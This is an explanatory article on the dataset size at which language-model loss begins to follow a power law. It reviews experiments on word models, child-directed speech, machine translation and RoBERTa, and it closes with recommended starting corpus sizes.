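For models of ordinary English prose that read words or pieces of words, the power-law region probably begins between 1 million and 10 million words. This estimate draws on experiments with samples ranging from tens of thousands to hundreds of millions of words. Nobody has measured an onset size that holds for text models in general, and few of the published figures are measured onsets. Some are the smallest samples that researchers tried, and others are the sizes at which a model became useful, which can be far larger than the size at which its loss began to follow a power law.

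### Curves that were already straight at the smallest size

The smallest sample in Hestness and colleagues' word-model experiment, 0.1% of the Billion Word corpus, held about 768,000 words. The fitted loss at that size was 1.3 nats below what a model could achieve from word frequencies alone. The team saw a flat region for photographs but reported none for text. The power-law region for the word models therefore began at or below about 768,000 words, possibly far below, since the team tested nothing smaller. The team tested character models on as few as about 77,000 words and again reported no flat region.

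These limits are somewhat uncertain, partly because the team fitted both curves without a floor. The TinyStories calculation described earlier shows that a curve can look straight where the bends from the ceiling and the floor nearly cancel. The word models also had a restricted vocabulary, which made their task easier than most.

Other learning curves start with larger datasets. The smallest of the ten subsets of web text that Yang and colleagues used had 10 million tokens, or about 7 million words, and a power law with a floor described the resulting curve. Jeha, Sedova and colleagues (2026), in *Mix, Don't Tune*, trained models on seven Arabic datasets, from 25 million to 2 billion distinct tokens. The loss fell steadily across this range, with smaller gains for the largest datasets.

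Lin and colleagues remark that earlier studies of training from scratch were already in the power phase at about 100,000 samples. This figure is hard to convert to words because a sample has no fixed length. It would be 2 million words if each sample were a 20-word sentence, and about 70 million if each were a block of 1,024 tokens. Lin and colleagues also made the remark only in passing, and did not themselves measure when the power phase begins in training from scratch.

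### The subset that did not fit

Kaplan and colleagues reported an exception at a larger size. Their formula for the combined effect of model size and dataset size failed only on the smallest subset of WebText2, which was 1/1,024 of the collection and had about 22 million tokens, or some 15 million words. One pass through it gave a model just 40 updates. They suspected a different regime because overfitting happened very early in training, but they also said that they had not investigated small datasets thoroughly.

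Their simpler curve, for a single large transformer, suggests that 15 million words is not too little text for a power law. It covers similar dataset sizes, and they mention no exceptions. At 22 million tokens, it predicts a loss of 4.05 nats, close to the joint formula's 4.07. Both are far below the roughly 7.6 nats that token frequencies alone would give. If the simpler curve included the smallest subset, the large model's loss there was close to the joint formula's prediction, and the poor fit must have come from models of other sizes.

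The batch size may have contributed. Kaplan and colleagues measured a critical batch size, beyond which larger batches bring little extra progress per update. It depends on the loss L that the model has reached:

critical batch size ≈ 2 × 10^8/L^4.76 tokens

At a loss of 4.05 nats, this gives a critical batch size of about 260,000 tokens, half the batch of 524,000 that they normally used. Earlier in training, at a loss of 6 nats, it gives only about 40,000. By their formulas, a model needs about three times as many tokens to reach the same loss with a batch twice the critical size as with very small batches. When text is plentiful, this only wastes computation. On a small subset, the extra tokens have to come from more passes over the same text, which give the model more chances to memorise it.

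The learning rate could have done even more harm. In Kaplan and colleagues' standard schedule, it rose for the first 3,000 updates and then fell slowly to zero. At 40 updates per pass over the smallest subset, the rise would take 75 passes. Yang and colleagues' models reached their lowest loss after 9 to 14 passes. A model that did so after a similar number of passes over this subset would have stopped improving while its learning rate was still below a fifth of its maximum. Kaplan and colleagues found that the choice of schedule hardly mattered as long as the sum of the learning rates was large enough and the rate fell to near zero at the end. Such a run would probably fail both conditions.

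The training procedure is therefore the more likely explanation, especially since Yang and colleagues fitted a power law down to half as many tokens. Retraining on the same subset with smaller batches and a shorter schedule would show whether this explanation is right, but the published results include no such test.

### Doubling subsets of speech to children

Feng and Frank (2026) made the most direct search for a power law at very small sizes in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*. They trained models on subsets of two corpora that doubled in size from 25,000 to 3.2 million words, drawing three samples at each size. One corpus consisted of transcripts from cameras worn by young children at home, and the other of artificial conversations written for a two-year-old. The models were small versions of GPT-2, with 13.9 million and 91.6 million parameters and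 a vocabulary of 7,500 tokens.

A power law with a floor had to meet five criteria, set before the results were seen. The fit had to give a precise and plausible exponent, do better than simpler curves, leave no pattern in the residuals, predict sizes left out of the fit, and give consistent results across the three samples. No fit met all five for either corpus at either model size. For the smaller model on the home recordings, predictions were within the expected error for at most two of the eight sizes when they were left out.

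A log-linear curve, in which each doubling of the dataset lowers the loss by the same number of nats, described that model better than a power law. Its corrected Akaike score, where lower is better, was 58.5, against 71.9 for the power law. The penalty for the power law's extra constant accounts for at most about 9 of those 13 points, so the log-linear curve must also have fitted the losses more closely. On log-log axes, a log-linear curve becomes steeper as the dataset grows, which is a sign of either the small-data region or poor tuning.

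The models may well have been poorly tuned. Every model made 20 passes over its text, with the same learning rate, dropout and weight decay. When Feng and Frank tried seven other combinations of settings, the original settings did best in none of 20 comparisons, and the combination with the strongest regularisation and 40 passes did best in 14. They say that their result does not rule out a power law under other training procedures. The result is moderate evidence that an experimenter with only 3 million words of everyday speech may not find a usable power-law region.

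In the same experiments, Feng and Frank also trained a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from counts of sequences up to five words long. Comparing a neural network with this model is a stricter practical check than comparing it with word frequencies. The 5-gram model beat the neural networks on small samples. The table shows the sample sizes between which GPT-2 overtook it, with both models scored on the same words.

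| Text and model | Original settings | Tuned settings |
|---|---|---|
| Home recordings, both models | 800,000 to 1.6 million words | 400,000 to 800,000 words |
| Artificial dialogue, smaller model | 400,000 to 800,000 words | 200,000 to 400,000 words |
| Artificial dialogue, larger model | 200,000 to 400,000 words | 200,000 to 400,000 words |

A neural network that predicts text worse than a 5-gram model has so far learned little beyond what counting word sequences would provide. Comparing network designs on that amount of training text is therefore unlikely to show which will be better with more text.

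### Translation from 377,000 words upwards

Machine translation provides an example of a threshold in translation quality rather than in the loss. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) trained English-to-Spanish systems on increasing amounts of text, doubling from 1/1,024 of a corpus to the whole, which had 385.7 million English words paired with their Spanish translations. They compared neural networks with an older statistical method that assembles translations from phrases found in its training data. They scored the output with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches one made by a person, on a scale from 0 to 100.

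On the smallest sample, about 377,000 words, the neural system scored 1.6 and the statistical system 16.4. The neural system overtook the statistical one at around 15 million words, and on the full corpus it scored 31.1 to the statistical system's 28.4. Over the ten doublings of the corpus, the neural system gained an average of 3 points per doubling and the statistical system 1.2. Koehn and Knowles illustrate the change with the neural system's translations of one headline, "A Republican strategy to counter the re-election of Obama". The Spanish output is translated back into English here.

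| Training text (English words) | Meaning of the Spanish output |
|---|---|
| 377,000 | A coordinating body for the announcement of self-determination |
| 753,000 | List of a strategy to fight the election of Ohio leaves |
| 1.5 million | Explosion carries out a divisive strategy to fight author elections |
| 3 million | A Republican strategy for the elimination of Obama's re-election |
| 6 million | Syrian strategy to counter Obama's re-election |
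| 12 million or more | A Republican strategy to counter Obama's re-election |

They call the translations respectable from 6 million words of training text, although the example at that size still turns "Republican" into "Syrian". They conclude that neural translation does not work with a few million words or fewer.

BLEU can show such a threshold even when the loss falls smoothly. It counts how many sequences of one, two, three and four words the output shares with the human translation, multiplies the four proportions and takes the fourth root. Suppose that a system gets each word right with probability p, independently of the others. The four proportions are then p, p², p³ and p⁴, so

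BLEU ≈ 100 × p^2.5

The score is 1.8 when p is 0.2, 10 when p is 0.4, and 28 when p is 0.6. Equal increases in accuracy raise the score by larger and larger amounts, so a system whose accuracy improves steadily seems not to improve at first and then to improve rapidly.

BLEU also depends only on the words the system outputs. If training raises the probability of the right word from 1% to 20% while a wrong word has 30%, the loss on that word falls by 3 nats, but a system that outputs the most likely word is still wrong. The systems trained on the least text had learned something, because their output was fluent Spanish, though it had little to do with the English. Learning what Spanish looks like lowers the loss considerably without producing any correct translations.

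The experiment therefore shows how much text these systems needed to be useful, and the power-law region of the loss may begin well below 6 million words. The amount of text needed to be useful also depends on the training procedure. Koehn and Knowles used default settings and allowed a vocabulary of 50,000 subwords, which is large for a sample of 377,000 words.

### The evidence on onset size

The table compares these figures. Where a study gives only words or only tokens, the other number is a rough estimate based on 1.4 tokens per word.

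| Study | Words | Tokens | What the figure marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hestness and colleagues, character models | 77,000 | 350,000 characters | Smallest size tested, with no flat region reported |
| Hestness and colleagues, word models | 768,000 | 768,000 | Smallest size tested, with no flat region reported |
| Bryant and Liu, TinyStories | 1.6 million | 2.2 million | Onset calculated from a fitted formula, not observed |
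| Feng and Frank, speech to children | 25,000 to 3.2 million | 35,000 to 4.5 million | Whole range tested, with no acceptable power law |
| Koehn and Knowles, translation | 6 million | 8.4 million | Observed threshold in translation quality, not in loss |
| Yang and colleagues, web text | 7 million | 10 million | Smallest size tested, included in a power law with a floor |
| Kaplan and colleagues, joint formula | 15 million | 22 million | Observed departure from the fit, possibly due to training settings |
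| Jeha and colleagues, Arabic web text | Not given | 25 million | Smallest size tested, with loss falling steadily from there |
| Lin and colleagues, remark on earlier studies | Unknown | 100,000 samples | Smallest size in those studies, described as in the power phase |

Hestness and colleagues found that word models followed a power law from 768,000 words, while Feng and Frank found that small GPT-2 models did not follow one up to 3.2 million. These results may not conflict, because the experiments differed in text, model, tuning and how strictly they tested for a power law. Hestness and colleagues searched for the best model at each size and tested no alternative to the power law. Feng and Frank used fixed settings and tests strict enough that some published power laws might fail them. Their curve also ended at 3.2 million words, so even if the power law began at 1 million, they had fewer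 than two doublings in which to see it.

### Skills that need more text than the loss does

A model whose loss follows a power law may still lack abilities that its users want. *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) compared RoBERTa models, which learn by filling in hidden words. The models were trained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words of Wikipedia and self-published books. The comparison also included the original RoBERTa, trained on about 30 billion words. For each of the three smallest training sets, the study used the models from the best three of 25 runs with different settings.

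Zhang and colleagues trained small classifiers to test whether the models' internal representations contained information such as parts of speech. They also checked whether the models gave a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair. They then fine-tuned the models and tested them on language-understanding tasks, such as answering questions about a passage.

| Ability | Words needed |
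|---|---|
| Representing syntax, such as parts of speech | About 10 million for 90% of the improvement |
| All the linguistic features tested, on average | Under 20 million for 90% of the improvement |
| Agreement, as between subject and verb | Nearly all the improvement between 1 million and 10 million |
| Long-distance links, as in questions with "what" or "who" | 90% of the improvement between 1 million and 100 million |
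| Working out what a pronoun refers to from common sense | Clear improvement only between 1 billion and 30 billion |
| Language-understanding tasks | Fastest improvement mostly above 1 billion, and still rising at 30 billion |
| Subtle rules for quantifiers, such as "at least" | Not learned well even at 30 billion |

The models were trained at sizes ten or more times apart, so figures such as 20 million are estimates from smooth curves drawn between those points. The differences between abilities are too large to be explained by this imprecision. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models learn agreement early because it is common and usually links nearby words, while long-distance links are rarer. This fits the theory, described earlier, that each context length has its own data threshold.

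Models trained on smaller corpora also learn grammar before world knowledge. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) trained models on transcripts of recordings from 20 families, with about 1,000 to 725,000 tokens per family. On a grammar test where guessing scores 50%, GPT-2 models trained on single families averaged 55%, and a model trained on all 2.8 million tokens scored 67%. On a test of basic world knowledge, both the single-family models and the model trained on all the data stayed at 50%.

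Much of the recent work at this scale comes from BabyLM, a yearly competition for models trained on about as much language as a child hears. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) explains the competition's limits of 10 million and 100 million words. Children hear between 2 million and 7 million words a year, or 24 million to 84 million by the age of 12, and the organisers rounded this up to 100 million. The smaller limit corresponds to the first two to five years. According to *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), entrants in the 2026 edition may train a model on up to ten times as many words as the corpus contains, counting repeats.

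The competition is a good source of training methods for small corpora, but a poor source of estimates for how many words it takes to reach the power-law region. It has only two corpus sizes, one ten times the other, and entrants change the model and often the text as well.

### What moves the onset

A larger vocabulary needs more text, because the model has to see each token several times to learn how to use it. If token frequencies follow Zipf's law, the rarest token in a vocabulary of V tokens makes up about 1/(V × S) of the text, where S is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/V. The table gives the amount of text in which that token would appear ten times on average.

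| Vocabulary | Tokens of text for ten appearances of the rarest token |
|---|---|
| 2,000 (Bryant and Liu's TinyStories models) | 160,000 |
| 7,500 (Feng and Frank) | 710,000 |
| 10,000 (Hestness and colleagues, word models) | 980,000 |
| 50,257 (GPT-2) | 5.7 million |

Ten appearances is an arbitrary standard, and a power law can begin before the model has learned its rarest tokens. But the calculation suggests that moving from a 10,000-word vocabulary to GPT-2's could multiply the number of words needed to reach the power-law region several times. This is a reason to choose a small vocabulary for a small corpus.

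Varied text contains more distinct words and topics, but the match between the training text and the validation text matters as much as variety. Feng and Frank's models predicted speech from the home they had trained on better than speech from other homes, by 0.77 bits per word. About 95% of that advantage came from the 6% of tested words that were missing from the model's training text. With the total fixed at 100,000 words, drawing them from 18 children instead of one lowered the loss on a mixture of all the children's speech by about 0.36 bits per word.

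Koehn and Knowles trained a neural translation system on 14 million words of medical text. It scored 39.4 BLEU on medical documents and 3.9 on legal ones. The number of words needed to reach the power-law region on one kind of text may therefore not hold for another.

The model's context length affects the left side of the curve because a batch must contain at least one full context, so long contexts force large batches. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* reports that this made models with long contexts harder to optimise on the smallest datasets. The researchers tried several context lengths at each dataset size, which is a sensible precaution for any series that starts with small datasets.

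Tuning can change a threshold by a factor of two. In three of the four comparisons in Feng and Frank's work, better settings let GPT-2 overtake the 5-gram model with half as many training words. It is risky to take settings from formulas based on larger experiments instead of searching for them. *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* (2026) tested Li and colleagues' learning-rate formula on models with about 255,000 to 2 million parameters and found that it consistently set the rate too high.

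### A starting range for a new corpus

For ordinary English prose, a vocabulary of 10,000 to 50,000 tokens and models tuned at every size, it is reasonable to start the doubling series at 1 million words and expect the slope to settle somewhere between 1 million and 10 million words (about 1.4 million to 14 million tokens). Starting too low is safer than starting too high, because the smallest runs take little compute and a series that starts too high can miss the beginning of the power-law region.

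The range is a judgement based on a few uneven experiments, so results from fewer than 10 million words should not guide forecasts or comparisons of designs until the tests in the previous section support them. For very simple text with a vocabulary of a few thousand tokens, the series could start at 100,000 words. For highly varied text, a very large vocabulary or long contexts, the power-law region could begin above 10 million words, and a first comparison of designs would be safer at 20 million to 30 million.

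The corpus has to be several times larger than the onset of the power-law region, because the slope must stay steady over a few doublings to count as settled. If three doublings are enough, an onset of 10 million words requires a corpus of 80 million, and an onset of 1 million requires 8 million.

Many languages have less text than that. *Overcoming Data Scarcity in Generative Language Modelling for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), a review, found an average of about 390,000 training sentences among studies that gave a count. The translation corpora that Koehn and Knowles used averaged between 8 and 25 words per sentence, so 390,000 sentences would be roughly 3 million to 10 million words. A corpus of that size might end before the start of the power-law region, and even if it reached that region, it would probably be too short to show a settled slope.

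Researchers in that position may gain more from adding text in another language than from measuring the learning curve. With 200 million Arabic tokens, Jeha and colleagues found that mixing English into the training text lowered the loss on Arabic as much as having two to three times as many distinct Arabic tokens. The gain grew with model size, and their smallest model, with 150 million parameters, showed none. Their experiment used far more than a few million words of Arabic, so it does not show whether a corpus that small would benefit similarly.
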